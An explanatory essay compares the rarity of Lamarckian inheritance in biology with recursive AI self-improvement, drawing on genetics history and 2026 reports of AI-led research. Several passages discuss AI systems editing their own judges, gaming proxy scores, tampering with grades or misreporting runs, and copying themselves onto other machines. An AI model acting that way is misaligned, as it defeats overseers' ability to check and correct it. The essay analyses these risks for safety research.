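# Does the rarity of Lamarckian inheritance in biology say anything about recursive AI self-improvement?

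## What Lamarckian inheritance and recursive self-improvement are

In Lamarckian inheritance, a parent passes on to its offspring useful changes that it acquired during its life in response to its conditions. It would be Lamarckian inheritance, for example, if a blacksmith's children were born with stronger arms because the blacksmith had built up strong arms at work. Biologists know of few real cases. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help to improve AI systems, and the improved systems help to make the next improvements.

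People compare Lamarckian inheritance with recursive self-improvement because both involve lineages that could change what they pass on. Organisms learn, but their genes carry almost none of what they learn to their offspring. Some take this as a hint that lineages that redesign themselves do badly in the long run, and expect the same of AI. Others answer that Lamarckian inheritance is rare only because organisms lack a mechanism for it, and that AI systems have one.

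### Heredity, Lamarck and Weismann

Organisms inherit mainly DNA, a long molecule that cells copy when they divide and whose sequence they use as instructions for making proteins. The copying is very accurate but not perfect, and a change in the sequence is called a mutation. Most mutations are harmful or have no noticeable effect. A few help their carriers survive and breed, and these spread over generations because the carriers leave more descendants. This process is called natural selection. In most animals, offspring can inherit a mutation only if it happens in the germline, the cells that give rise to eggs and sperm, so a mutation in a skin cell is not passed on.

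The heritable record of an organism or AI system is whatever is copied to the next generation. This is mainly DNA in organisms, and the code, training data and weights in AI systems. Weights are the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts and that determine what the network does. Write-back is the step that puts something an organism acquires during its life, or an AI system acquires in use, into the heritable record. Lamarckian inheritance needs write-back, unlike ordinary Darwinian evolution.

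In *Philosophie Zoologique* (1809), the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck argued that a change in the environment changes an animal's needs, new needs bring new habits, habits reshape the organs the animal uses, and its young inherit the reshaped organs. The stock example is the giraffe that stretched for high leaves. Koonin and Wolf (2009), in *Is evolution Darwinian or/and Lamarckian?*, point out that the inheritance of acquired traits was folk wisdom in Lamarck's day, and that his contribution was to build a theory of evolution on it. They also stress that Lamarck meant only useful changes to the body, a point that later retellings tend to lose.

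Charles Darwin considered undirected variation and selection more important, but he never rejected Lamarck's mechanism. He gave it a minor role in the first edition of *On the Origin of Species* and a growing one in later editions. Koonin and Wolf trace the shift to an objection by the engineer Fleeming Jenkin. Jenkin argued that if offspring blend their parents' traits, a rare new variant loses half its strength at every cross and soon disappears, however useful it is. Darwin had no theory of heredity that could answer this. Inheritance of acquired traits partly avoided the problem, because a whole population living under the same conditions would change together.

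In the 1880s the German biologist August Weismann argued that the germline is separate from the rest of the body, so offspring do not inherit changes to the body. He also cut the tails off rodents and bred them, and their young had full-length tails. This experiment is weaker evidence against Lamarck than its fame suggests. Lamarck's theory did not predict that the young would inherit the loss, because losing a tail this way is neither useful nor a result of habit. The separation of germline and body was a much more serious objection.

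Politics and scandal then damaged the idea more than any experiment did. Paul Kammerer, a Viennese researcher, spent two decades trying to prove it with amphibians, until a colleague found that the dark pads on his showcase toad came from injected ink. In the Soviet Union, Trofim Lysenko made a version of it official doctrine and wrecked the country's genetics research for decades. Koonin and Wolf think this history made the idea repulsive to most biologists. Few people cared to look for Lamarckian inheritance during much of the twentieth century, which may be part of why it seems rare.

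### What would count as Lamarckian, and how to test for it

Koonin and Wolf, of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information, restate Lamarck's scheme in terms of genes. A change to the genome is Lamarckian if an environmental factor causes it, it is heritable, it falls on a specific gene or genes, and it adapts the organism to that same factor. In Darwinian evolution, the environment only filters heritable changes that arose anyway.

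The Darwinian route therefore needs much less machinery. A Lamarckian organism needs a mechanism that responds to the condition, reaches the right place in the genome and makes the right change there. For the blacksmith's arms, that would mean working backwards from a thicker muscle to the DNA changes that would produce one in a child. No known mechanism can do that. The task is far easier in the cases biologists have found that come close to Lamarck's scheme, such as CRISPR, an immune system in which microbes store pieces of viral DNA in their own genomes.

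In 1943 Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück published the fluctuation test, an experiment that could distinguish the two routes in bacteria. When many millions of bacteria are spread on a plate with a virus that kills them, a few cells usually survive and grow into visible colonies, whose descendants are also resistant. Contact with the virus may have made those few cells resistant, or they may already have been resistant through chance mutations, and the virus killed only the others. A single plate can't show which explanation is right, because either would produce a few colonies.

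Luria and Delbrück looked at how much the number of colonies varied from one culture to another. They started many small cultures, each from so few cells that a resistant one among them was unlikely. They let every culture grow large with no virus present, then spread each one on its own plate with the virus and counted the colonies. For comparison, they tested repeated samples from a single culture in the same way.

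If exposure causes resistance, every cell on every plate has the same tiny chance of becoming resistant. The number of resistant colonies per plate then follows a Poisson distribution, which describes rare independent events and has a variance equal to its mean. With a mean of 10 colonies, the standard deviation is about 3, and nearly all plates have between 3 and 20 colonies.

If the mutations happen during growth, before any virus arrives, their timing strongly affects the number of resistant cells. A mutant that appears at the end leaves one resistant cell, while one that appears ten divisions earlier leaves 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Early mutations are rarer because the culture is smaller then. If the final culture has *N* cells, there are *N*/2ᵏ cells *k* divisions before the end. If each cell has a chance *μ* of mutating, those cells produce on average *μN*/2ᵏ mutants, each with 2ᵏ descendants.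 Every round of division therefore adds the same amount, *μN*, to the average count. But the amount it adds to the variance is *μN*/2ᵏ × (2ᵏ)², or *μN* × 2ᵏ, which doubles with each division further back. Most plates should therefore have few colonies or none, and an occasional plate should have a very large number.

Luria and Delbrück found this pattern. Counts from separate cultures varied far more than a Poisson distribution predicts, while counts from samples of the single culture varied about as much as it predicts, so careless plating could not explain the difference. This showed that the mutations had arisen before the bacteria were exposed to the virus.

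The test was poorly suited to detecting a slower directed change, because a virus that kills quickly gives a cell little time to respond. But it is one of thousands of experiments that have shown the dominance of random mutation, and the most notable of them, according to Koonin and Wolf (2016) in *Just how Lamarckian is CRISPR-Cas immunity*. A mutation is "random" in this sense if its chance of occurring does not depend on whether it would help. Random mutation can dominate and still have exceptions. The same paper treats the specificity of the mutations as the deciding mark of a Lamarckian process, and describes a continuum from purely random to highly specific change.

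### Recursive self-improvement by late 2026

The idea of recursive self-improvement in AI goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good in the 1960s. Good thought the first "ultraintelligent machine" would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it (Scribner, 2026, *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*).

Usage of the term "recursive self-improvement" has since split. *Technical primer*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2026, reserves it for full automation, in which no human intervenes in making the next system. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) includes any process in which AI helps with its own research and development and the better systems then help more. Nothing yet met the narrow definition in late 2026. The broad definition is more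 useful here because the comparison with heredity does not depend on whether humans are involved.

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, give the process a compact form:

*X*ₖ₊₁ = *I*ₖ(*X*ₖ; *Φ*ₖ)

Here *X* is the thing being modified, *Φ* is the feedback on how well it did, and *I* is the improver, the mechanism that proposes changes, evaluates them and applies the ones it selects. If *I* stays fixed, the system may keep getting better at its tasks without getting better at improving itself. Liu and colleagues call the process recursive only when *I* itself changes. They warn that a series of better agents does not establish that the process is recursive.

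Three quite different activities go under the name, and they had got to very different places by late 2026.

Today's models generally don't change their own weights while people use them. What a model picks up in a conversation stays in its context, the text it is working from, and is lost when the conversation ends unless software saves it. Models do learn from their own output during training. For instance, a training run can generate solutions, keep those that pass a check, and adjust the weights to match. Genewein and colleagues still list continual learning beyond the context among the large open problems.

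Some agents rewrite their own code. An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out tasks over many steps, and a harness of instructions, stored memories and ordinary software surrounds the model. An agent that can edit files can change its harness without changing the model's weights. Researchers have built many such systems, but Liu and colleagues still consider a reliable version future work, because it is hard to find which part is limiting the system, the feedback can be wrong, and a later change can undo an earlier gain.

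AI systems that help a laboratory build their successor had gone furthest. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic published further figures that September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and did none of the measured work wholly on its own, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. One Claude model studied how the tasks were done and another graded the degree of automation, so the measurements were not fully independent.

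METR, an independent evaluator, went into the company to check how much all this speeds up progress. By Globaia's summary, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier pace, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times, and that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speed-up. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model. Readers have to take some of this on trust because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

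So the activity closest to Lamarck's giraffe, in which a model's experience in use changes what it passes on, is the least developed, while the most developed looks more like the work of an engineering department.

### Three sources of heritable change

Heritable change can come from blind variation, in which changes arise regardless of whether they are useful, and an evaluator then determines which are kept. In nature the evaluator is survival, and in AI it is a test suite, a human judge or a reward model, which is a model that scores another model's outputs.

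It can also come from inherited learning, where an individual adjusts to its conditions and the adjustment enters the record. This is Lamarck's scheme.

It can also come from design with foresight. A designer considers a change, predicts its effect and makes it, possibly before any individual has met the situation it is meant for. An engineer who expects the next model to run short of memory can alter its architecture in advance, without any earlier model having acquired the change. Lamarck's theory doesn't include foresight, because his animals respond to needs they already have and their organs change with their habits. The real mechanisms that resemble his scheme don't involve foresight either. When some critics objected to the label "Lamarckian" because it historically implies purpose in evolution, Koonin and Wolf replied that such mechanisms "have nothing to do with teleology" and evolved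 because they bias mutation in useful directions.

AI self-redesign may well count as design. If it does, the rarity of Lamarckian inheritance is evidence about a different process, and is relevant to AI only to the extent that the two processes face the same difficulties. No animal deliberately redesigns its own genome, so biology has no record of such lineages failing or succeeding.

But much AI development involves little foresight. Anthropic describes most progress in the field as incremental, with researchers scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. When the company asks Claude to speed up the code that trains a small model, Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. Each rewrite is better than a blind guess, but which ones are kept still depends on measured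 speed and correctness checks. The Japanese company Sakana AI reports that a language model discovered and wrote a new training algorithm, DiscoPOP, through an evolutionary loop over many generations, which is nearer to variation and selection than to planning. And a company that trains its next model on records of how people used the last one is doing something close to inherited learning. AI development mixes foresight, selection and inherited learning, in proportions that nobody has measured.

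### Matching the parts

Genewein and colleagues liken an AI system's code and hardware designs to genes, and the data that AI systems produce to human culture. Several parts of the analogy fit badly, including a model's weights. Weights come from code and data together, a little like a grown brain comes from genes and culture, but anyone who has the file can copy them exactly, which nobody can do with a brain.

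| Biological heredity | AI development | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| DNA | Weights, code and training data | Partly. Weights are both what engineers copy and what does the work; a body is separate from its DNA |
| Parent and offspring | A model and its successor | Poorly. A successor may start from fresh weights and take only code and data, from many earlier models at once |
| Germline | The files from which developers build the next version | Partly. Access rules keep these files apart from everyday use, and a company can change its rules |
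| Learning during life | Conversation text, saved notes, logs of use | Fairly well |
| Write-back, rare in animals | Training on logs of use; saving an edit to an agent's code | Well |
| Mutation | A change to weights, code or data | Poorly where someone chose the change for its predicted effect; fairly well in random search |
| Natural selection | Test suites, reward models, human judges | Poorly. A harmful change can pass a test, and the lineage continues for as long as someone pays for it |

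## The case that the rarity is a warning

The argument that the rarity of Lamarckian inheritance is a warning about recursive AI self-improvement starts from a puzzle. A young rat that already knew which foods had poisoned its mother would have a head start on other rats. Animals with that kind of head start should have taken over long ago, but they haven't.

Nobody seems to have published the argument in full. The version below is a reconstruction, and each writer cited supplies one piece of it, often written for a different purpose.

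1. Inheriting useful acquired changes would be a great advantage.
2. Life has had billions of years, and an immense number of lineages, in which such inheritance could have arisen.
3. It is almost absent.
4. So something tends to defeat it.
5. Whatever defeats it is general, and applies to any lineage that rewrites its own heritable record.
6. So AI lineages that redesign themselves will tend to fail or degrade.

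Step 3 has the best support. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, describes how the animals of one generation usually perform many billions of learning steps between them, then die, and their learning is lost. Pope agrees with the case for a warning only on these facts, and uses them to argue that evolution is a bad analogy for AI training.

Step 1 is weaker than it looks, because bodies acquire damage as well as skill. In *The first obstacle to Lamarckian evolution*, the biologist J. Flegr points out that organisms mostly react to extreme stress in ways that do them no good, and that muscles strengthening with training are a special case. People repeatedly exposed to foreign chemicals tend to develop allergies, and people who live with noise tend to go deaf. A mechanism that wrote every acquired change into the genes would pass on the deafness along with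 the muscles. Lamarckian inheritance would be a great advantage only if something first sorted the useful changes from the rest.

Step 2 relies on the number of years and lineages evolution has had, but evolution is a narrow search. Natural selection has trouble building a mechanism whose parts are useless until all of them are in place. *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* contrasts this with a human programmer, who can design a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon and can add one part now because a later part will need it. If write-back requires many such parts, its absence after billions of years is weaker evidence than it sounds.

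Most of the weight falls on step 5, since without it the argument is only about cells.

### Reasons to expect trouble in any lineage

A defender of step 5 needs reasons that also hold for software. The simplest is that a working design has far more ways to get worse than to get better. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) demonstrates this with a 1,791-byte program, written by an AI model, that trains a small language model to output the same program, which then trains the next model, and so on. Errors in the output act as mutations. Over three generations of 20 offspring each, 43 were exact copies and 17 carried mutations, all of them lethal. One mutation garbled a file name, so the next step could not find the new model.

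How bad the odds are depends on how big a change is and how much it touches. In a standard model that goes back to the statistician Ronald Fisher, an organism has *n* traits and lies at a distance *d* from the best combination of them. A change of size *r* in a random direction is an improvement with a probability of about

*P* = 1 − Φ(*r*√*n* / 2*d*)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 100 traits, a change one-tenth as large as the remaining distance helps about 31% of the time. A change four times that size helps about 2% of the time.

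Engineers don't pick directions at random. The defender can answer that foresight improves the odds only as far as predictions are accurate, and that predictions get worse as the changes get larger. That is probably true, but it is mainly a reason to test changes before keeping them, because a lineage can survive many bad changes if it can discard them with little loss.

Errors in the testing itself are harder to discard. Suppose an AI system edits the part of itself that judges edits. A bad edit to the judge makes the system worse at noticing bad edits, including that one. If each edit has a 0.99 probability of leaving the judge sound, and nothing repairs the damage, the chance that the judge is still sound is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, after 100 edits and about 5% after 300. These figures depend heavily on the assumption that nothing repairs the damage, because anyone who keeps an old copy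 of the judge can compare it with the new one. Some current systems avoid the problem by keeping the program that makes the improvements fixed. AIDE², an AI research agent, rewrites its own code to produce better versions of itself, but Liu and colleagues note that the outer program making the improvements doesn't change during the main run.

The standard of success inside a lineage can also drift away from real success. An animal can't measure how many descendants it will leave, so it learns from stand-ins such as pain and sweetness. AI systems also learn from stand-ins, such as test scores and reward models. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) proves in a simple model that when the stand-in is wrong, extra search only brings the system to the wrong behavior sooner. A bad habit that an animal learns normally dies with the animal, but with write-back its young would start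 life with the habit.

### Slow selection as a check on fast learning

The best argument for this view is that slow selection from outside corrects fast learning. Gwern Branwen's essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* applies this argument to companies, animals and AI. Branwen describes many systems as two nested loops. The inner loop learns quickly and efficiently from a proxy that may be misguided. The outer loop, which is slow and wasteful, corrects it by selecting on the result that matters, such as whether an animal breeds or a company survives.

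An inner loop is useful because the outer loop gives so little feedback. If a company's only feedback were whether it went bankrupt, it would get one bit of information about millions or billions of decisions, and almost no clue about which of them were mistakes. So companies guide their decisions with internal measures, such as the number of daily users. These give far more information, far sooner, but they can be wrong for years, and the company still has to make money eventually.

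Branwen's main AI example is a set of agents that DeepMind trained in 2018 to play capture-the-flag in the video game Quake. Within a match, each agent learned from points for events such as capturing a flag. Points come often, so agents learn from them quickly, but an agent can earn many points while neglecting its team and still lose the match. The researchers therefore added an outer loop. They trained a population of 30 agents, compared them on matches won, and replaced the weaker ones with copies of the better ones that had mutated internal rewards and learning settings. This removed rewards that led agents to play badly, because those agents lost more matches.

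Branwen expects that without the outer loop, the Quake agents might settle into playing for themselves or using greedy tactics that win early but lose later. Without it, harmful mutations would slowly build up in humans, and an economy would come to resemble the Soviet Union's.

The essay's medical example is the closest parallel to an AI system that can edit its own checks. People with leprosy or diabetes can lose the ability to feel pain and then injure themselves badly without noticing. The physician Paul Brand spent years on gloves and socks that measured heat and pressure and warned the wearer. Patients ignored the warnings when stopping was inconvenient. When Brand's project added electric shocks, some patients switched the device off, did the dangerous thing, and switched it back on. Branwen infers that pain protects people partly because they can't turn it off.

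This argument extends easily to heredity, though Branwen doesn't apply it there. The separation of germline and body protects the outer loop. Each generation starts from a genetic record that survival has already filtered, and whatever its members learn wrongly is lost when they die. If the inner loop could write what it learned back into that record, those errors could be inherited before survival had filtered them.

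This is the strongest version of the warning, but it still falls short of step 6. Write-back leaves the outer loop in place, so selection would still remove a Lamarckian animal's bad edits. The danger arises when bad edits enter the record faster than selection can remove them. Branwen makes a similar point about plain copying errors: at an error rate of even one in millions, human cells would accumulate damage faster than selection could remove it. Branwen doesn't oppose self-improvement, and thinks systems "can and should" rely less on the outer loop as the inner one gets better, but shouldn't drop it entirely while the two favor different outcomes. Companies hardly evolve today because they can't copy themselves, and Branwen suggests they might improve very quickly once they consist mostly of software.

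Genes' control over brains can also be loose and still work. *Biomimetic alignment* compares animal brains to superintelligences that much simpler genes must somehow control, and says this might either guide AI safety research or show that the problem is harder than people realized. Contraception shows how far a brain can depart from doing what spreads its genes.

Some builders of self-improving agents already protect an outer check. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent with an editable "genome" of prompts, tools and notes, and a fixed "kernel" that contains the scoring programs, the version history and the budget limits. The agent therefore cannot tamper with its own grade. The kernel also logs the agent's actions directly, so the agent cannot raise its score by misreporting what it ran. Brand's switchable shocks had no such protection against tampering. But people chose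 the scores and may have chosen badly, so the scores are not ground truth.

*We die because it's a computational necessity*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, is the closest published argument to this warning, though it reaches a similar design by different reasoning. It extends the split between germline and body to AI. A system that must keep a recoverable description of itself can't use any method that would destroy that description. If the system has *n* bits and the copying machinery takes up *c* of them, it can run at most 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ different programs instead of 2ⁿ. The author predicts that an advanced AI would freeze its core algorithms and send out disposable sub-agents to do the risky work, but cautions that the results may contain mistakes and may not be relevant to safety. The constraint looks mild for software, since a backup on another disk satisfies it.

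### Three explanations of the rarity

The "something" in step 4 could be any of three quite different things.

Lamarckian inheritance may be rare because evolution cannot reach it. Flegr knows of no mechanism that carries information from proteins back to DNA. The enzyme reverse transcriptase copies RNA into DNA, but that step is far easier than getting information from proteins into RNA. If this is the whole explanation, the rarity has no bearing on AI, because an AI system can change its heritable record by saving a file.

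Lamarckian inheritance may also be rare because inheriting what a parent acquired does more harm than good. Sasaki and Tokoro (1999), in *Evolving Learnable Neural Networks under Changing Environments*, simulated small neural networks that learned to tell food from poison, and varied how much of that learning offspring inherited. In changing environments, the populations that inherited none of it adapted best. The subtitle of their 1997 paper *Adaptation toward Changing Environments* was "Why Darwinian in Nature", so they evidently saw a link to the rarity in real organisms. But de Bruin, Glette and Ellefsen (2026), in *Lamarckian Inheritance in Dynamic Environments*, find that either Lamarckian or Darwinian inheritance can work better, depending on how much the environments require conflicting behavior and how well the agents can anticipate the next one.

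The third possibility is that Lamarckian inheritance is evolutionarily unstable, meaning that lineages do acquire it but rivals without it later displace them. Asexual reproduction in animals is probably like this. Asexual species keep arising, but most belong to young, scattered lineages, which suggests that they seldom last. Finding the same pattern for Lamarckian inheritance would support the warning.

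Only the last two explanations suggest a general hazard, and the hazards differ. If write-back has no net benefit, an AI lineage that uses it should do badly fairly soon, and its builders can stop using it. If write-back is unstable, a lineage that does well early on may still fail later.

The rarity can't settle which of the three explanations is right, because all three lead to it. Suppose there are four equally likely possibilities: these three, and a fourth in which Lamarckian inheritance can evolve, benefits organisms and lasts. Learning that it is rare rules out the fourth and raises each of the others from 25% to 33%. The two that involve a hazard go from 50% to 67% combined. The starting numbers are arbitrary, but the conclusion doesn't depend on them. The rarity is some evidence of a hazard, and equally strong evidence that organisms never had a way to do it. Telling the explanations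 apart requires looking at mechanisms and at the exceptions.

### Three forecasts for AI

Step 6 is as vague as step 4. "Fail or degrade" might mean that AI systems won't improve themselves at all, that they will do so more slowly than many expect, or that they will improve quickly at the wrong thing.

The forecast of no self-improvement is hard to defend under the broad definition, because Claude already leads part of Anthropic's research. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2026) makes a weaker claim without relying on biology, arguing that self-improvement is less likely than most models assume because of what AI systems would want. Salib recommends putting more regulatory effort into the other risks of AI.

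Slower self-improvement fits better with the reasons above. If most changes are harmful, much of the effort goes into finding and discarding them. Hintze also let small models mutate their own weights, and those lineages broke down, stopped changing, or adapted a little and stalled. If the improver never gets better, gains can dwindle even when no step has gone wrong.

The most serious forecast is that self-improvement will go wrong, which could happen even if it doesn't slow down. An AI lineage could become more capable with every generation while its safeguards decay. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) argues for this possibility directly from how AI systems change, on the grounds that selection and inheritance can sustain or amplify safety risks. Biology is a poor test of this possibility because a natural lineage that kept getting better at the wrong thing would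 leave fewer descendants and disappear, while the owners of an AI lineage with the same fault might give it more computing power.

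## The case that biology's limits do not bind AI

People who reject the warning do so for two reasons. Some hold that the limit doesn't apply to AI systems because they have machinery that organisms lack for writing acquired improvements back into what the next generation inherits. Others hold that AI development is so unlike evolution that a pattern in one tells us little about the other. The two replies often appear together, but they are in some tension, because the first likens AI lineages to Lamarck's account of giraffes passing on acquired traits, and people who give the second largely reject such comparisons.

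### The parts that organisms lack

The first reply goes back at least to Farmer and Belin (1990), who predicted in *Artificial Life* that within fifty to a hundred years people would create organisms, some in software and some from altered DNA, that would reproduce and evolve beyond their original design. The software organisms' genetic material would almost certainly be in a form that computers could read and easily modify. At first people would modify it for commercial reasons, much as car makers change cars by redrawing the blueprints. Farmer and Belin call this "symbiotic Lamarckian evolution", because one species edits another's genome for the benefit of both. Later the artificial organisms would become intelligent enough to edit themselves.

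Farmer and Belin's giraffe realizes that its offspring would do better with longer necks and carries out the genetic engineering. Unlike in Lamarck's account, stretching its own neck does nothing for its young. They call this process Lamarckian, but it is design with foresight. They expected it to speed up evolution about as much as human culture had, and culture was also their main evidence that acquired changes are worth passing on.

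Farmer and Belin thought the main obstacle for DNA-based organisms would be predicting what an edit to the genome would do, rather than making the edit, because genes act together. Researchers had already engineered pigs to produce better meat, and the pigs had developed serious health problems. Ordinary computer programs weren't promising either, since a small random change usually breaks them.

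Neural networks get around part of this difficulty. No engineer can look at billions of weights and say which ones to change, but training calculates whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would reduce the error, and then adjusts them all. The blacksmith's body has no comparable way to work back from a stronger arm to the genes that would produce one. Working backward like this might take something like intelligence, which would explain why animals never began to do it and why human organizations and their machines can. The training calculation still covers only small changes, and it depends on a measure of error that somebody chose.

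Pope's argument is more about how much learning is lost between generations than about the mechanism of inheritance. Pope assumes that a human brain makes two learning updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. If culture passes on only one ten-thousandth of what people learn, the next generation still receives the equivalent of over 100,000 updates in the time evolution takes to make one. Pope argues that human abilities rose sharply once culture began to preserve some of the learning that had been lost with each generation.

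AI developers put most of their computing power into a few large training runs. They don't train millions of small models, delete them all, and then make one slight change to the design, so they don't waste learning on the scale that evolution does. Pope concludes that evolution's history is no guide to AI, and compares evolution to a car company whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Those explosions give other car makers no reason to fear that cars in general tend to explode.

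A biological precedent can be ruled out for AI only if its cause is known. Pope has a specific account of why human abilities rose so suddenly, and can check whether AI development has the same feature. The rarity of Lamarckian inheritance has at least three possible explanations, and Pope's reasoning shows only that AI escapes one of them, that organisms lack the machinery to pass on acquired traits. Pope also concedes that developers train each new leading model from scratch, but answers that this loses little because each one uses far more computing power than the last. Pope doesn't think that retaining more of what earlier models learned is automatically safe, because when models refine the data that later models learn from, feedback could move an AI away from values compatible with human ones.

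*Instrumental succession*, a 2026 paper on the gradual transfer of agency to AI, finds Lamarckian inheritance in the first stage of language model training, when a model learns to predict a huge body of human writing. People's common word choices appear often in that writing, so they become part of the model's structure. This shows that acquired information can enter a heritable record on a vast scale. But because the "parents" here are people, the example is little evidence about whether a lineage can keep adding acquired information to its own record.

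Some people are alarmed that AI has the machinery for Lamarckian inheritance. In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper in *PNAS* on "evolvable AI", their term for AI systems that can evolve. Such systems will be able to inherit acquired traits and improve by design without waiting for lucky mutations, according to Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* mentions other features that would speed them up, namely add-on modules, the merging of several models into one, and large libraries of public code from which a system could borrow, as bacteria borrow resistance genes from other lineages.

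Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want people to keep complete control over how AI systems reproduce. According to the abstract reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, their proposals include restricting replication and treating variants of a model as genetic material. Their fear is nearly the opposite of the worry drawn from the rarity of Lamarckian inheritance, which is that lineages with write-back tend to break down. If such lineages did break down, their speed would be less of a threat. Both worries can be right only if safeguards break down while capabilities keep growing.

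### Whether AI development is much like evolution

The biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents. AI systems arguably meet all three conditions, and dog breeds do too. Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?* that these conditions are too weak to support predictions about what AI systems will be like.

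Boudry and Friederich borrow an idea from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space" with several dimensions. One dimension is how accurate copying is. Another is whether specialized cells handle reproduction, as in animals with a germline, or there is no clear division, as in slime molds. A third is whether small changes have small effects on success or very uneven ones. Boudry and Friederich add a dimension for whether traits come only from parents or also from unrelated contemporaries. They care most about how far an intelligent agent directs the process, by choosing which changes to try or which to keep.

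The textbook Darwinian population has a germline, small blind variations and inheritance from parents alone. AI lineages are very different. Developers copy ideas from rivals, replace whole designs at once, and have some idea of what a change will do. Boudry and Friederich use these differences to argue against the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who claimed that natural selection will make AI systems selfish. Selection does not always have that effect, since breeders have used it to make many dogs meek.

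The same reasoning weakens step 5 of the warning, the claim that whatever defeats Lamarckian inheritance applies to any lineage that rewrites itself. Biologists learned how rare such inheritance is mostly from populations in or near one corner of the space, and a rule that holds there may fail elsewhere. But distance from that corner doesn't by itself show which rules fail. A lineage that edits its own judge can accumulate errors in the judge unless the foresight behind the edits extends to those errors. Boudry and Friederich also warn that a domesticated AI, meaning one whose reproduction people control, need not be safe. Some breeders select dogs for aggression, and an army might select AI systems for killing. They call AI self-modification "speculative and ill-understood". It has since become less speculative, but it is still ill-understood.

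Maarten Boudry has since welcomed the paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, noting that it draws a similar distinction. In its "breeder" scenarios, people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, while in its "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises without human control. He then sent *PNAS* a letter, *Domesticated, not feral*, agreeing that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat but calling their assessment of how close it is "overstated".

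*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) is strongest on the breeder scenarios, where it argues that as AI systems get more complex, a breeder has to judge them by their behavior, and tests of behavior can easily miss rare catastrophic failures. If a system fails disastrously once in 100,000 uses, a developer who runs 10,000 tests has about a 90% chance of seeing no failures. The intelligent direction that separates AI from blind evolution is therefore limited by what the people directing it can detect.

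Their other points are more mixed. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting or by breaking into other machines, though they grant that this is not yet a result of evolution. They also argue that because society could collapse, policy should address the worst case within the range of expert opinion. That may be good policy, but it doesn't make the worst case more likely. The whole exchange is about who will control the reproduction of AI systems and how soon that control could be lost, so it doesn't test whether lineages with write-back last.

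Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects to a more specific comparison, in which AI training corresponds to evolution and the trained model to a human brain. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes identifies three features of this comparison: an automatic outer process searches for an inner algorithm; the outer process does most of the design work, leaving people with a result they don't understand; and the inner algorithm is intelligent by itself, without the outer process still running. Byrnes thinks that AGI, or AI with a person's general abilities, could well arrive with two of these features but probably not with all three.

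Byrnes prefers to compare the genome to the code for training a model, learning during life to training, and an adult's thought and action to the trained model. In this analogy, engineers take the place of evolution. They work as the designers of flying machines did, by studying wings and the physics of flight and testing ideas, rather than by breeding generations of random contraptions. Byrnes expects engineers to stay in that role because automated search suits algorithms that take little compute to run but are horribly complicated, such as one that recognizes trucks in pictures. Learning algorithms take a lot of compute to run and are fairly simple in principle.

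That reason has weakened. Byrnes was writing in the days of GPT-3, and could say that people had directly invented every well-known learning algorithm. An automated search has since produced Sakana AI's DiscoPOP. The search used a language model that had learned a good deal about the field to propose candidates, so it was hardly blind. Byrnes's larger point about design therefore holds up better than the prediction about who would do the designing.

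Byrnes's analogy also challenges the idea that AI development already keeps what each generation learns. If training is a lifetime and the code is the genome, a new model that starts from fresh weights doesn't inherit its predecessor's learning, just as a young rat doesn't inherit its parents'. So whether AI already has Lamarckian inheritance depends partly on whether you count weights as genes or as experience. The clearest case is a trained model that helps write the code or data for the next one, because it passes on something acquired in training whichever way you count the weights.

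### Why evolution did not get there first

Neither reply fully answers the puzzle behind the warning, which is why animals don't have write-back if it is so useful. In *The Wisdom of Nature* (2008), Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a test for such puzzles. For any drug or genetic change meant to improve healthy people, they ask why, if it really is an improvement, we have "not already evolved to be that way." Someone with no answer should suspect a hidden drawback. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) compares this to G. K. Chesterton's advice not to clear away a fence until you know what it is for. The same advice applies to the separation of germline and body.

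One of the three kinds of answer Bostrom and Sandberg accept is that the tradeoffs have changed. The human brain is 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, so a brain that needed more energy was a risk when food was scarce, but people can now eat enough to support one. Write-back has probably become less risky in a similar way, because a developer can edit a copy, test it and delete it, whereas a bad edit to an animal's genome can't be restored from a backup and could end its line.

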